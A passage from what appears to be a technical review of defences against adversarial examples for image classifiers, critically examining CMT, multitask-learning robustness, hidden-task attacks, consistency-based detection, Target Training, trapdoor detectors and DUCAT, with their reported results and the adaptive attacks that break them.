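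In the grey-box test, Wang and colleagues ran the joint-loss attack on 100 MNIST images at each confidence level.

| Non-targeted success rate | κ = 0 | κ = 5 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 100% | 100% |
| CMT with gradient lock | 8% | 0% |

The targeted version never succeeded against the defended network. These results look much stronger than any in the transfer tests, but there are several reasons to doubt them.

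In the 2018 version, the lock had no randomness. It passed Z′ through two fully connected layers and multiplied the result by Z, which lengthened the gradient's path and linked the two outputs. The accepted version replaced this with the random list, but every figure in the grey-box table is the same, including the 8%. Only the name of the attacker changed, from "nearly-white-box" to "grey-box". The clean accuracies with CMT and the false-alarm rates are also identical, so these results most likely describe the older lock.

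One experiment clearly belongs to the new design, though it included only the random lock and not the second output or the joint loss. Wang and colleagues added the lock to an MNIST network with p = 0.3 and attacked 1,000 images with the ordinary non-targeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The lock reduced the attack's success rate.

At p = 0.3, the list contains a zero for the correct class 70% of the time, and the system then loses the logit that should have won. A classifier that read its answer from Z* could be right at most about 40% of the time, even with lucky guesses among the deleted classes. The reported accuracy on clean MNIST images is 99.4%, so Wang and colleagues must have switched the randomness off for that measurement, used a p close to 1 or read the answer from Z. Their description of the measurement mentions both Z* and Z. Anyone rebuilding CMT will have to choose a setting, and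 should use the same one to measure clean accuracy, false alarms and resistance to attack.

The 0% success rates are themselves suspicious. The Carlini-Wagner attack penalises large perturbations but sets no upper limit on their size, so it could in principle change every pixel in an image of a 1 until the result was a genuine image of a 7. The main output would then be 7 and the second output would be 7's partner, as they are for nearly all clean images of a 7. An image that fools the system therefore exists for practically every starting image, and a 0% success rate means that the search failed to find one.

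*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a similar check for attacks of limited size. Suppose a detector and classifier together withstand every perturbation up to size ε. One can then combine them into a classifier that never rejects an image and withstands every perturbation up to ε/2. Given an attacked image, it searches all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2. Any other accepted image it finds is within ε of the original, so its label must also be correct.

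The search would be far too slow to use, but it lets an evaluator translate a claim about detection into a claim about classification. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The same reasoning applied to CMT's grey-box table would imply an MNIST classifier that withstands perturbations of almost any size, which is impossible.

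### The cost of CMT and its admitted limits

CMT reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 78.6% to 76.5% and had no measurable effect on MNIST. This loss of 2.1 points is smaller than the loss PGD training usually causes, but it may be an underestimate. Wang and colleagues elsewhere give the undefended CIFAR-10 network an accuracy of 80.1%, which would make the loss 3.6 points. According to the 2018 version, the 76.5% covers only clean images that the detector accepted. With 3.92% rejected, the system would correctly classify 73.5% of all clean images. Processing 10,000 images took about four times as long on CIFAR-10 and five times as long on MNIST, although the extra time was less than half a millisecond per image.

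Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their grey-box defence works by gradient masking and that JSMA "can still effectively find adversarial examples" in that setting, but they give no success rate for JSMA. They also say that the quality of the Classmap depends on the attack used to build it.

They also admit that they did not test CMT on ImageNet, where they expect it to be difficult, partly because large datasets have more complicated patterns of adversarial examples. The Classmap itself is another obstacle. Ozbulak and colleagues found that most transferred adversarial examples stay within the model's top five classes for the clean image. With 1,000 classes, hundreds of the averages in each pᵢ would then be close to zero, and tiny differences would decide which was the smallest. Wang and colleagues also suggest that models trained on large datasets are naturally more robust, so that gradient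 attacks struggle to fool them within a reasonable budget. A defender should not count on this, because DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack had already fooled ImageNet classifiers with very small perturbations.

*Multi-Task Learning with Self-Defined Tasks for Adversarial Robustness of Deep Networks* (2024) develops the idea of a second output by creating extra tasks from the existing class labels. The defender trains the network on these tasks alongside the main one and uses their predictions to decide when to reject an input. The paper reports improvements on five datasets. The extra tasks are meant to stay hidden from the attacker, so this defence, like CMT's lock, needs to be tested against an attacker who knows them.

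## Training one network on several real tasks

CMT's second output learns from the class labels and a table of label pairs, so training it adds no new information about the image. A second task can instead have its own labels. For example, a network for street scenes might assign each pixel to a class such as road or car (semantic segmentation) and also estimate the distance to the object shown there. These networks usually have a shared backbone, which turns the image into features, and a smaller head for each task, which turns the features into an answer.

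An attacker who wants every output to be wrong needs one perturbation that works on all the tasks, but one who only wants the segmentation to be wrong can ignore the depth output. Extra tasks hinder the second attacker only if learning them has made the shared features harder to disturb. Robustness to attacks on all tasks and robustness to attacks on a single task therefore need separate evidence, and defending an ordinary classifier requires evidence of the latter.

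### How task gradients combine

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks. Their theorem covers the attacker who goes for all tasks at once:

1. Define vulnerability as the largest change in the loss that a perturbation of length r can cause, averaged over images.
2. For small r the loss is nearly linear, so under the ℓ2 measure this change is about r times the length of the gradient.
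3. Give the M tasks equal weight. The joint gradient is then the average of the task gradients, g = (1/M)(g₁ + … + g_M).
4. Expand its squared length: ‖g‖² = (1/M²) [ Σᵢ ‖gᵢ‖² + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ ].
5. Assume that each task's gradient averages to zero over the images and that all have the same variance σ². The expected value of gᵢ·gⱼ is then the covariance of the two gradients.

The result is

vulnerability ∝ √( [ 1 + (2/M) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(gᵢ, gⱼ)/σ² ] / M )

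If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to √( [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M ).

| Correlation between task gradients | One task | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With uncorrelated gradients, vulnerability keeps falling as 1/√M. With a correlation of 0.5 it never falls below 0.71, however many tasks the network learns.

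When two tasks are uncorrelated, their gradients are at right angles, so the best joint step points halfway between them and raises each loss by only 0.71 times as much as a step aimed at that task alone. But an attacker who targets only one task still gets the full effect on it, so the theorem does not imply any protection for a task attacked alone.

Its assumptions are also strong. Mao and colleagues justify assuming a zero average gradient by saying that the model has converged, but convergence brings the average gradient to zero with respect to the parameters, not necessarily with respect to the image. The assumption that the tasks' gradients are equal in size matters more. Suppose the first task's gradient has length 1 and the second's has length 4, at right angles. The joint gradient has length √17/2, about 2.06, so adding an uncorrelated task roughly doubles the vulnerability.

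### Attacks on all tasks and attacks on one

Mao and colleagues ran experiments on Cityscapes, a dataset of driving scenes, and on 11 tasks from Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes. All their attacks were non-targeted and used the ℓ∞ measure, although the derivation uses ℓ2. They scored segmentation by mIoU, on a scale from 0 to 100. This score divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages the result over classes.

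Under a PGD attack on all tasks on Cityscapes, a network trained on segmentation, depth and image reconstruction scored 16.36 on segmentation, compared with 15.75 for one trained only on segmentation. Its depth error was 5.81, compared with 6.81 for a network trained only on depth. On Taskonomy, training on several tasks improved segmentation by up to 7 points and reduced errors on other tasks by up to 60%. At least part of any such gain arises because the attacker must divide one perturbation among several tasks.

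Attacks on one task are the better test of the features. For these attacks, Mao and colleagues trained each network on a main task and gave the auxiliary tasks a small weight in the loss. Their results on Cityscapes at ε = 4/255 include the Houdini attack, which directly targets the mIoU score.

| Attack on the main task | Segmentation alone (mIoU) | With reconstruction | Depth alone (error) | With segmentation |
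|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.58 | 49.61 | 1.799 | 1.792 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 10.15 | 11.22 | 10.8 | 9.69 |
| PGD with momentum, 100 steps | 9.90 | 10.93 | 12.04 | 10.72 |
| Houdini, 100 steps | 5.04 | 6.24 | – | – |

The auxiliary task helps in every row, but not enough to make the network usable. Houdini still lowers the better segmentation network's score from 49.61 to 6.24.

Mao and colleagues trained 110 networks on Taskonomy, one for each combination of a main task and a single auxiliary task. Under 50-step PGD on the main task, 90 of them did better than the network trained on the main task alone, and the average improvement over all 110 was 10.23%. Adding segmentation as the auxiliary task reduced the error of one kind of depth estimation by 59%, while adding reshading, which predicts how the scene looks under different lighting, increased it by 8%.

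The count of 90 is weaker evidence than it looks. For each pair, Mao and colleagues tried two weights for the auxiliary task and kept the one that gave the more robust network. If the runs differed only by chance, the better of two would still beat a single baseline two times in three, or in about 73 of the 110 pairs. Each baseline also appears in ten comparisons, so one baseline that scored low by chance can produce many wins.

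Adding a depth prediction task also helped an adversarially trained segmentation network, whose score under the Houdini attack rose from 17.05 to 19.45. However, the published algorithm attacks each batch twice for the multitask network, once on the main task and once on all tasks, and updates the parameters after each attack. The single-task network gets one attack and one update per batch, so the extra training could explain some of the gain.

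### When an added task makes the network weaker

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), tested the idea more widely, with 935 multitask networks on Taskonomy. They confirmed the earlier result under ℓ2 attacks, but extra tasks did not reliably help under ℓ∞ attacks, whether the attack was on one task or all of them. The benefit also disappeared with attack budgets above 4/255 or with larger backbones. With ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 backbones, 80% of the two-task networks were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than the matching single-task networks.

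They explain this with marginal vulnerability, the change in a network's vulnerability when the attacker adds one more task to those already under attack. For equally weighted tasks they derive the bound

marginal vulnerability ≤ ε · ( average ‖g_new‖ + largest average ‖gᵢ‖ among the earlier tasks )

The bound depends on the sensitivity of the new task and of the most sensitive old task, not on the number of tasks. It only limits the damage a new task can do. Because both terms are positive, it cannot show that a particular task will make the network safer.

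Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks on five tasks and attacked first one task, then two, and so on. Vulnerability often rose as they attacked more tasks. In two of the four sequences they show, most of the rise came when they added segmentation. This fits the example of gradients with lengths 1 and 4, in which one sensitive task outweighs the benefit of averaging.

### Reweighting and the weighted gradient attack

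If some tasks dominate the joint loss, a defender might reduce their weights. Ghamizi and colleagues compared equally weighted networks with networks that used weights from earlier work on clean performance. They scored each network by its relative vulnerability:

(error after the attack − error before) / error before

A lower value is better, but the measure favours networks with a high initial error. An error that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a value of 0.8, while one that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 gives only 0.5.

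The tuned weights looked very effective against ordinary PGD at 8/255. The researchers then tried Auto-PGD, which sets its own step size, and their own weighted gradient attack (WGD).

| Main task, with auxiliary task | Weights | PGD | Auto-PGD | WGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, with depth | equal | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| | tuned | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Depth, with segmentation | equal | 5.74 | 17.17 | 12.86 |
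| | tuned | 1.25 | 18.27 | 12.66 |
| Surface normals, with segmentation | equal | 7.43 | 12.99 | 13.05 |
| | tuned | 6.61 | 12.35 | 17.00 |

For depth, tuning the weights reduced vulnerability by more than three quarters under PGD but not at all under the two stronger attacks, so the apparent gain was mostly gradient masking. Ghamizi and colleagues call both stronger attacks adaptive, but Auto-PGD adapts only its own search and uses no knowledge of the defence. A general-purpose attack better than PGD was therefore enough to reveal the masking.

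WGD recalculates the weight of each task at every step k of the attack:

ratioᵢ(k) = Lᵢ(k) / Lᵢ(0),  weightᵢ(k) = ratioᵢ(k) / average ratio

Suppose the attack has raised the depth loss from 1.0 to 3.0 and the segmentation loss from 2.0 to 2.5. The ratios are 3 and 1.25, their average is 2.125, and the weights are 1.41 for depth and 0.59 for segmentation. The stated purpose is to make the attack also affect tasks that contribute little to the joint loss, but the formula as printed does the opposite here, giving more weight to the task that has already suffered more. When reimplementing WGD, it is worth also trying the inverse ratio and keeping whichever version gives the stronger attack.

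Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remedy is to add less vulnerable tasks. Their results only partly support this, because a task's vulnerability does not determine whether learning it will help another task. With equal weights and Auto-PGD, adding segmentation lowered the vulnerability of surface normals from 19.02 to 12.99, even though segmentation had raised joint vulnerability most. For edge detection, every auxiliary task they tried raised vulnerability from the single-task network's 81.77 to at least 135.4.

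### Auxiliary tasks with adversarial training

Since ordinary multitask training gives so little protection, the more useful question is whether an extra task improves adversarial training. Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GAT*, add a head for the auxiliary task, train the network, and then remove the head, so the finished product is an ordinary classifier. Each training step works as follows:

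1. Attack the batch with ten-step PGD at 8/255, using only the main task's loss.
2. Compute the losses of both tasks on the clean and the attacked images.
3. Add a penalty on the relation between the two tasks' gradients, (1 − cos²φ) · ‖g₁ − g₂‖² / ‖g₁ + g₂‖², where φ is the angle between them.
4. Choose weights for all these losses with an algorithm that looks for an update that lowers every one of them, and update the parameters.

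The penalty is 0 for parallel gradients and 1 for equally long gradients at right angles. GAT therefore trains the tasks' gradients to align, whereas unrelated gradients are better under Mao and colleagues' theorem. The theorem does not apply here, because GAT is meant to protect only the main task.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet-50 and three auxiliary tasks: determining whether the picture shows a vehicle or an animal, how far it has been rotated, and how its 16 pieces have been shuffled.

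| Auxiliary task | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.49% | 39.09% | 27.01% |
| Vehicle or animal | 73.70% | 48.38% | 32.54% |
| Rotation | 56.51% | 36.13% | 13.82% |
| Shuffled pieces | 43.99% | 32.95% | 29.63% |

Only the vehicle-or-animal task beats the baseline under both attacks. Its labels follow from the class labels, so it adds no information about the pictures, and much of its benefit depends on how the losses are weighted. With equal weights for all losses, robust accuracy with this task was 32.16%, lower than with no auxiliary task. A fair control would apply the same weighting to the clean and attacked losses of the main task alone.

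GAT's baseline is also weak. GAT raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 42.5% to 46.6%, but Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% from the same architecture with plain PGD training. The auxiliary task therefore did not make up for a less effective training recipe.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. For the network trained on shuffled pieces, Ghamizi and colleagues report 23.00% accuracy under Auto-PGD and 29.63% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack includes Auto-PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher if the network and images are the same. They also report that transferred examples reduced the single-task network's accuracy to 1.53%, far below its 27.01% under AutoAttack. If the perturbation budgets were the same, the white-box figures greatly overstate the single-task network's robustness.

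GAT's results on chest X-rays have a similar problem. Adding the patient's gender as an auxiliary task raised the AUC under attack for one lung condition from 50.0% to 83.0%, but lowered it for another from 55.7% to 31.5%. In several cases the AUC was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests the attack was not working properly.

### Hiding a task from the attacker

Some defences rely on keeping the extra tasks secret. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, tested how much secrecy helps when the attacker has the backbone. This is realistic because many developers build on a public backbone without changing it. Their attacker also has the heads of the visible tasks, or at least their outputs, but not the hidden task's head or any labels for it.

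The attack exploits forgetting. The attacker copies the backbone and trains the copy further on only the visible tasks, so that it loses features needed for the hidden task. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that makes the original backbone produce features like the copy's. A stronger version exaggerates the difference between the two sets of features and adds a penalty for errors on the visible tasks.

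On CelebA, a dataset of faces with yes-or-no labels, the stronger version reduced the accuracy of a hidden smile detector from 92.1% to 30.6%, with ε at 8 pixel levels. Average accuracy on the visible tasks was 99.8%. When the attacker could see only the outputs of the visible heads, the smile detector's accuracy fell to 22.9%. Accuracy on another hidden task, recognising sleeve length in clothing photographs, fell from 85.7% to 17.7%.

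Keeping a task secret therefore gives it little protection if it shares a public backbone. However, the experiment does not show that an attacker can evade a hidden consistency check. To do so, the attacker would have to make the hidden output agree with the wrong main answer, which is harder than just causing an error.

An attacker who does know all the tasks can choose which one to damage. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks*, maximise the loss of one task while requiring that no other task's loss exceeds its value on the clean image. Their attack gives the other tasks negative weights and adjusts them at every step:

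wᵢ ← wᵢ − λ · [ Lᵢ(x + δ) − Lᵢ(x) ]

If the attack starts to harm the depth output, the depth loss rises, its weight becomes more negative, and the next step repairs the damage. Guo and colleagues report that this works on indoor and driving scenes, including against adversarially trained networks. An operator monitoring the depth output would see nothing unusual while the segmentation failed. The two outputs might still contradict each other, so a defence has to compare them.

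### Checking whether two tasks agree

In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) make this comparison for driving scenes. One model draws a labelled box around each object, and a separate model outlines each object's shape. This check needs no Classmap, because both models should produce the same object labels in the same places.

A box and an outline match if they have the same label and overlap enough, for instance by 50%. With m matches among n₁ boxes and n₂ outlines, the consistency score simplifies to

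C = 2m / (n₁ + n₂)

If the first model finds 10 objects, the second finds 8, and 7 match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the first model report 40 objects, of which only 4 match the second model's 9, the score falls to 8/49, or 0.16. The system raises an alarm when the score is below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked 11 models with 40-step PGD at 16/255 on 1,000 images and tested all 30 pairs of a box model and an outline model. Every pair had an AUC above 85%, most exceeded 95%, and the best reached 99.9%. The best pairs had similar architectures, which is surprising because attacks transfer easily between similar models. Their outputs match closely on clean images, but an attack that fools both models makes them output different false objects. The detector did worse against smaller perturbations, which a careful attacker would prefer. A budget of 8/255 was enough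 to cut one box model's accuracy score from 30.2 to 4.2.

The white-box tests include an attacker who knows about the check. This attacker tries to cause errors in both models while making their outputs similar, and β sets the weight on similarity.

| Attack | Box model's score | Outline model's score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the box model | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
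| On both models | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both models and their agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Even with β at 0.995, the AUC was 0.95. This is better evidence than most detectors have, but the attack was not the strongest one available. It compared the models' proposals before the models removed duplicate boxes, whereas the alarm depends on the final boxes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's loss could be improved.

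The attacker also tried to disrupt the whole scene, but removing one pedestrian might be enough. Suppose each model finds 10 objects and 9 match, for a score of 0.90. If an attack removes one matching pedestrian from both outputs, 8 of the remaining 9 objects match and the score is 0.89. No sensible threshold would detect such a small drop, so the detector needs to be tested against attacks on single objects in both models.

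### Choosing an auxiliary task and testing the gain

A task that suits an agreement check may be a poor auxiliary task for training, and vice versa. An agreement check should use two tasks whose outputs agree on clean images and are hard for an attacker to change together. This favours separate backbones, unless a test against an attacker who knows about the check shows otherwise. An auxiliary training task has to improve the features that the main task uses.

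Auxiliary tasks could be screened by training a network on attacks against each task alone and measuring the main task's robust accuracy. Ghamizi and colleagues ran this test in their GAT experiments. Robust accuracy was 41.98% for vehicle or animal, 12.22% for rotation and 1.64% for shuffled pieces, and the tasks ranked in the same order under the full method. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but a task whose robustness does not carry over to the main task at all is an unpromising choice.

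Defenders can also screen auxiliary tasks with less computation. In the 2022 study, Ghamizi and colleagues found that vulnerability on a ResNet-18 correlated at 0.94 with vulnerability on a ResNet-50, while results after 50 of 150 training epochs correlated with the final ones at only 0.55. Clean performance had the highest correlation, 0.98, but some of that agreement is built in because relative vulnerability has the clean error in its denominator. A defender should check that the small network ranks the auxiliary tasks correctly for their main task.

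To show that the gain is real, the defender should compare the result with a single-task network that has the same backbone, images, number of updates and amount of tuning. The attacks should target only the main task and include Auto-PGD and examples transferred from the single-task network. On CIFAR-10, the single-task network should be about as robust as Gowal and colleagues' baseline. As a further control, the defender can train a network with the auxiliary labels randomly shuffled among the images. If it performs as well as the network trained with the correct labels, the gain does not come from the information in those labels.

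## Adding extra classes that capture adversarial examples

A non-targeted attack pushes an input into whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so a defender can try to choose that class in advance. The defender adds a dummy class for each real class and trains the network so that "dummy cat" is the nearest wrong answer for a picture of a cat. If an attack changes the network's answer from "cat" to "dummy cat", the system treats "dummy cat" as "cat" and still answers correctly. CMT has to reject such an input, which leads to false alarms, whereas a system with dummy classes can answer every input.

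This defence works only if the attack stops in the dummy class. An attacker who knows that the system turns "dummy cat" back into "cat" has no reason to stop there, and the published scores for these defences depend heavily on whether the test attack was designed to account for this mapping.

### Training on duplicated images

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, proposed the simplest version and called it Target Training. For k real classes the network has 2k outputs, and each training step works as follows:

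1. Take a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Add an exact copy of every image to the batch.
3. Give each copy the label i + k, where i is the label of the original.
4. Update the network on the doubled batch with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

At inference, a final layer with no weights adds the two probabilities for each class, yᵢ = sᵢ + sᵢ₊ₖ, and the system outputs the class with the largest sum.

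The network cannot tell an image from its copy, so it does best by dividing the probability between the two labels. If the pair has a total probability of p, the average loss over the two copies is

−½ log sᵢ − ½ log sᵢ₊ₖ

This is smallest when both probabilities equal p/2. The outputs Lindqvist reports for ten CIFAR-10 images are close to this even split. For a clean picture of a frog, the network assigned 0.527 to "frog" and 0.473 to the corresponding dummy class.

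DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 look for the smallest perturbation that changes the top output. In a Target Training network, the boundary between "frog" and "dummy frog" runs very close to every picture of a frog, so these attacks cross it with a tiny perturbation and stop. The network then adds the two probabilities and still predicts "frog". In the printed examples, the clean airplane, automobile, dog and truck all had a higher probability in the dummy class than in the real one, so an attack that only checks whether the top output differs from the label would count the unperturbed picture as a success.

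The later version of this work, *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, reports these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under non-targeted attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarial training | Target Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – | 86.7% |
| DeepFool | 8.6% | 24.0% | 86.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2, κ = 0 | 8.5% | 22.8% | 84.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞, κ = 0 | 23.6% | 21.4% | 21.3% |

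The second and third rows do not show robust accuracies, because DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack have no perturbation budget. A high accuracy under these attacks means that the search stopped too early, as in CMT's grey-box test. Even where accuracy is low, the defence may be real, because the adversarially trained network could have forced the attacks to use much larger perturbations, and the comparison does not include their size. Under DeepFool, Target Training loses only 0.1 points of its clean accuracy, as one would expect if the attack returns nearly unaltered images.

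Running the ℓ2 attack for longer increased the defence's accuracy, from 85.6% after 1,000 iterations to 86.2% after 100,000 in the 2020 version. Lindqvist attributes this to the attack being steered into the dummy classes, which is probably right. If so, the attack was not minimising the system's chance of being correct, and the result is only weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attack that does.

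### Attacking through the summing layer

Such an attacker would include the final layer in the calculation. At the even split, the training loss is −log p + log 2, where p is the summed probability. This is the ordinary loss plus a constant, so duplicating the images adds nothing to ordinary training, and the summed output should be about as vulnerable as that of an undefended classifier. The ℓ∞ row of the table fits this prediction, with 21.3% for Target Training and 23.6% for the undefended network.

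For the same row, the 2020 version reported 84.2% for Target Training under the ℓ∞ attack. The 2021 version reports that figure for a test it calls "adaptive", in which the attack uses a copy of the network without its summing layer. Leaving out the layer gives the attacker less information about the system, so this is the weaker of the two tests despite its name.

Attacks that spend a fixed budget, such as PGD, do not stop at the nearest boundary, so duplicates do not protect against them. Lindqvist therefore replaces each duplicate with an adversarial example from the expected attack, still labelled i + k. This requires the defender to know the attack in advance and to add a separate set of dummy classes for each further attack of this kind. A network trained this way on PGD examples was 76.3% accurate against PGD when the attack ignored the summing layer, but 7.1% accurate when it took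 the layer into account. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 40, accuracy was 7.3% even when the attack ignored the summing layer.

Oddly, DeepFool and the ℓ2 attack did equally badly in both of the 2021 tests. The software may explain this, since those two attacks came from one library and the ℓ∞ and PGD attacks came from another. If the first library uses the scores that enter the softmax, its attacks bypass the summing layer even when the evaluator includes it. Anyone who repeats the experiment should check which outputs each attack receives.

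The adversarially trained baseline is unreliable too. Its accuracy was 76.2% under direct PGD but 10.0% on PGD examples transferred from the undefended network. A transferred attack should not do better than a direct one, so masked gradients probably weakened the direct attack.

### Splitting each class in two

Levi and Kontorovich also double the number of classes, but they train on attacked images throughout. Each clean image keeps its label y, and its attacked version gets the label y + C, where C is the number of real classes. To classify an image, the system reduces the 2C outputs to C by keeping the larger probability in each pair, a step called the projection. It then chooses the class with the highest remaining probability.

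They reason that a single boundary around both clean and attacked cats has to be complicated, while two separate regions can each have a simple one. A standard bound on the gap between training error and test error grows with

√( (V + log(C/δ)) / n )

where V measures how complicated the boundaries can be, n is the number of training images and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. Doubling C adds only log 2 to the numerator, whereas simpler boundaries might halve V. With V = 100, ten classes and δ = 0.05, the bound falls by 27%. Levi and Kontorovich offer this only as a plausibility argument, because it assumes perturbations fixed before training, and a real attacker adapts them to the network.

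On CIFAR-10, the method's clean accuracy was 95.01%, compared with 95.43% for ordinary training. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack depended on how the attacker treated the projection.

| Attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ignores the projection | 50.31% |
| Guesses the projection | 47.82% |
| Uses the exact projection | 40.08% |

Standard adversarial training had 51.52%, so a test that ignored the projection would have made the method appear to gain ten points of clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness. Levi and Kontorovich use the lowest figure as their main result, though they consider an attacker who knows the projection unrealistic, because a defender could publish the network without the projection or change it at any time. But the choice of projection hardly mattered against such an attacker. Adding or averaging the pair of values, instead of taking the larger, gave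 between 39.8% and 40.0%.

### Trapdoors and their break

Shawn Shan and colleagues use the same lure in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), but reject the inputs it catches. They plant a "trapdoor", or honeypot, by adding a small pattern to some training images and labelling those images with a chosen class. The network learns to associate the pattern with that class, which gives an attack a short route to it. The attack's perturbation then tends to produce the same internal features as the pattern.

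The defender averages the features h(x) over many images with the pattern to get a signature φ, and rejects any input whose features point in nearly the same direction:

h(x)·φ / ( ‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖ ) > τ

Shan and colleagues reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, took two and a half hours to break an early version of the defence, using the same ε of 8/255. The first attempt used a weighted sum of the classifier's loss and the detector's score, like the joint-loss attack on CMT, and reduced the AUC to 0.46. The weight on the detector's score needed some tuning, since 5 was too small and 10 was too large.

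The second attempt needed no weight. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the attack takes a step that raises the classifier's loss. If the image is already misclassified, the attack takes a step that lowers the detector's score. To stop the first kind of step from undoing the second, Carlini removes the part of it that would change the detector's score. With g for the gradient of the loss and d for the gradient of the score, the step follows

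g − d · (d·g) / ‖d‖²

If g = (2, 1) and d = (0, 1), the attack moves along (2, 0). The formula printed in the paper divides by ‖d‖‖g‖ instead, which removes the right amount only when the two gradients have the same length. The AUC fell to 0.02, so the detector rated nearly all attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones. With the threshold set to reject 10% of clean images, the detector caught no attacks.

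Keeping the signature secret does not help. The defence assumes that ordinary attacks fall into the trapdoor, so an attacker can run an ordinary attack on many images, average the resulting features and use that average in place of φ.

Carlini called the break partial because Shan and colleagues had by then added randomness and further layers to the defence, and he had not tested his attack on the new version. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, also broke the published version, including its random choice of which neurons to compare. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and an ε of 0.01, their attack succeeded on 100% of images, compared with 2% in the original evaluation. The attack aimed for randomly chosen classes, which is harder than causing any error. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the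 examples evaded the detector.

### Dummy-class training with soft labels

The most developed defence of this kind is DUCAT, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of four methods: PGD training, TRADES, MART and Consistency-AT, which trains the network to make similar predictions when an attack starts from two altered versions of the same image. On more than 80% of the test images, a ten-step PGD attack fooled either all four networks or none. Up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four.

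Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that it is too strict to require the same label for an image and its attacked version. The overlap is real, but it may have a simpler explanation. Some images lie close to another class, so they are hard to classify for any network trained on the same data with the same budget. The experiment cannot show whether the cause is a bad training goal or a set of hard images.

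DUCAT gives the network 2C outputs. The extra ones add 5,130 parameters to a ResNet-18 with ten classes, and the additional training time averaged 13% over the four methods. The labels divide the weight between a class and its dummy. For a clean image x with class y and its attacked version x′, the loss is

½ [ −β₁ log p(y | x) − (1 − β₁) log p(y + C | x) ] + ½ [ −β₂ log p(y + C | x′) − (1 − β₂) log p(y | x′) ]

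The default settings are β₁ = 0.75 and β₂ = 1, so a clean image of a cat has a label of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat". Wang, Liu and colleagues call this a two-hot soft label because two entries are above zero. With β₂ = 1, an attacked image of a cat has an ordinary hard label of 1 for "dummy cat".

Suppose the network gives a clean image of a cat a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dummy cat", and gives the attacked version 0.5 for "dummy cat". The clean part of the loss is 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 1.61 = 0.79, the attacked part is 0.69, and the average is 0.74.

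The system projects dummy classes onto real ones after the network has run. It finds the largest of the 2C logits and, if that logit belongs to a dummy class, subtracts C from the class number to get the corresponding real class.

### Why hard labels failed

Wang, Liu and colleagues tried the obvious design, which assigns every clean image to its real class and every attacked image to the dummy class (β₁ = β₂ = 1). Accuracy was very high on clean images and under the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but it collapsed under AutoAttack.

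They explain that the network had memorised the PGD examples. With hard labels, the easiest way to lower the loss is to recognise the traces that PGD leaves, just as a network can learn the regular pattern of FGSM in label leaking. An attack that leaves different traces does not trigger the dummy class, and the rest of the network has had little training against it. Assigning a quarter of each clean label to the dummy class makes "dummy cat" respond to cats in general, including those without PGD's traces.

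Soft labels did not entirely remove the danger of overfitting. DUCAT trains the network with the base method for 105 of the 130 epochs on CIFAR-10 and uses the dummy labels only for the rest. When Wang, Liu and colleagues introduced the labels at epoch 100, accuracy under AutoAttack was up to 20 points below accuracy under PGD. Waiting until epoch 120 left the network too little time to learn them. Because introducing the labels five epochs early causes overfitting, the defence needs careful monitoring with an attack that the trainer did not use.

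### The results under AutoAttack

With the chosen settings, DUCAT appeared to improve clean and robust accuracy together. The following results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Base method | Clean, base alone | Clean, with DUCAT | AutoAttack, base alone | AutoAttack, with DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 82.92% | 88.81% | 46.74% | 58.61% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 77.74% | 47.62% | 48.17% |
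| MART | 77.93% | 80.65% | 46.70% | 50.18% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 89.51% | 47.72% | 57.18% |

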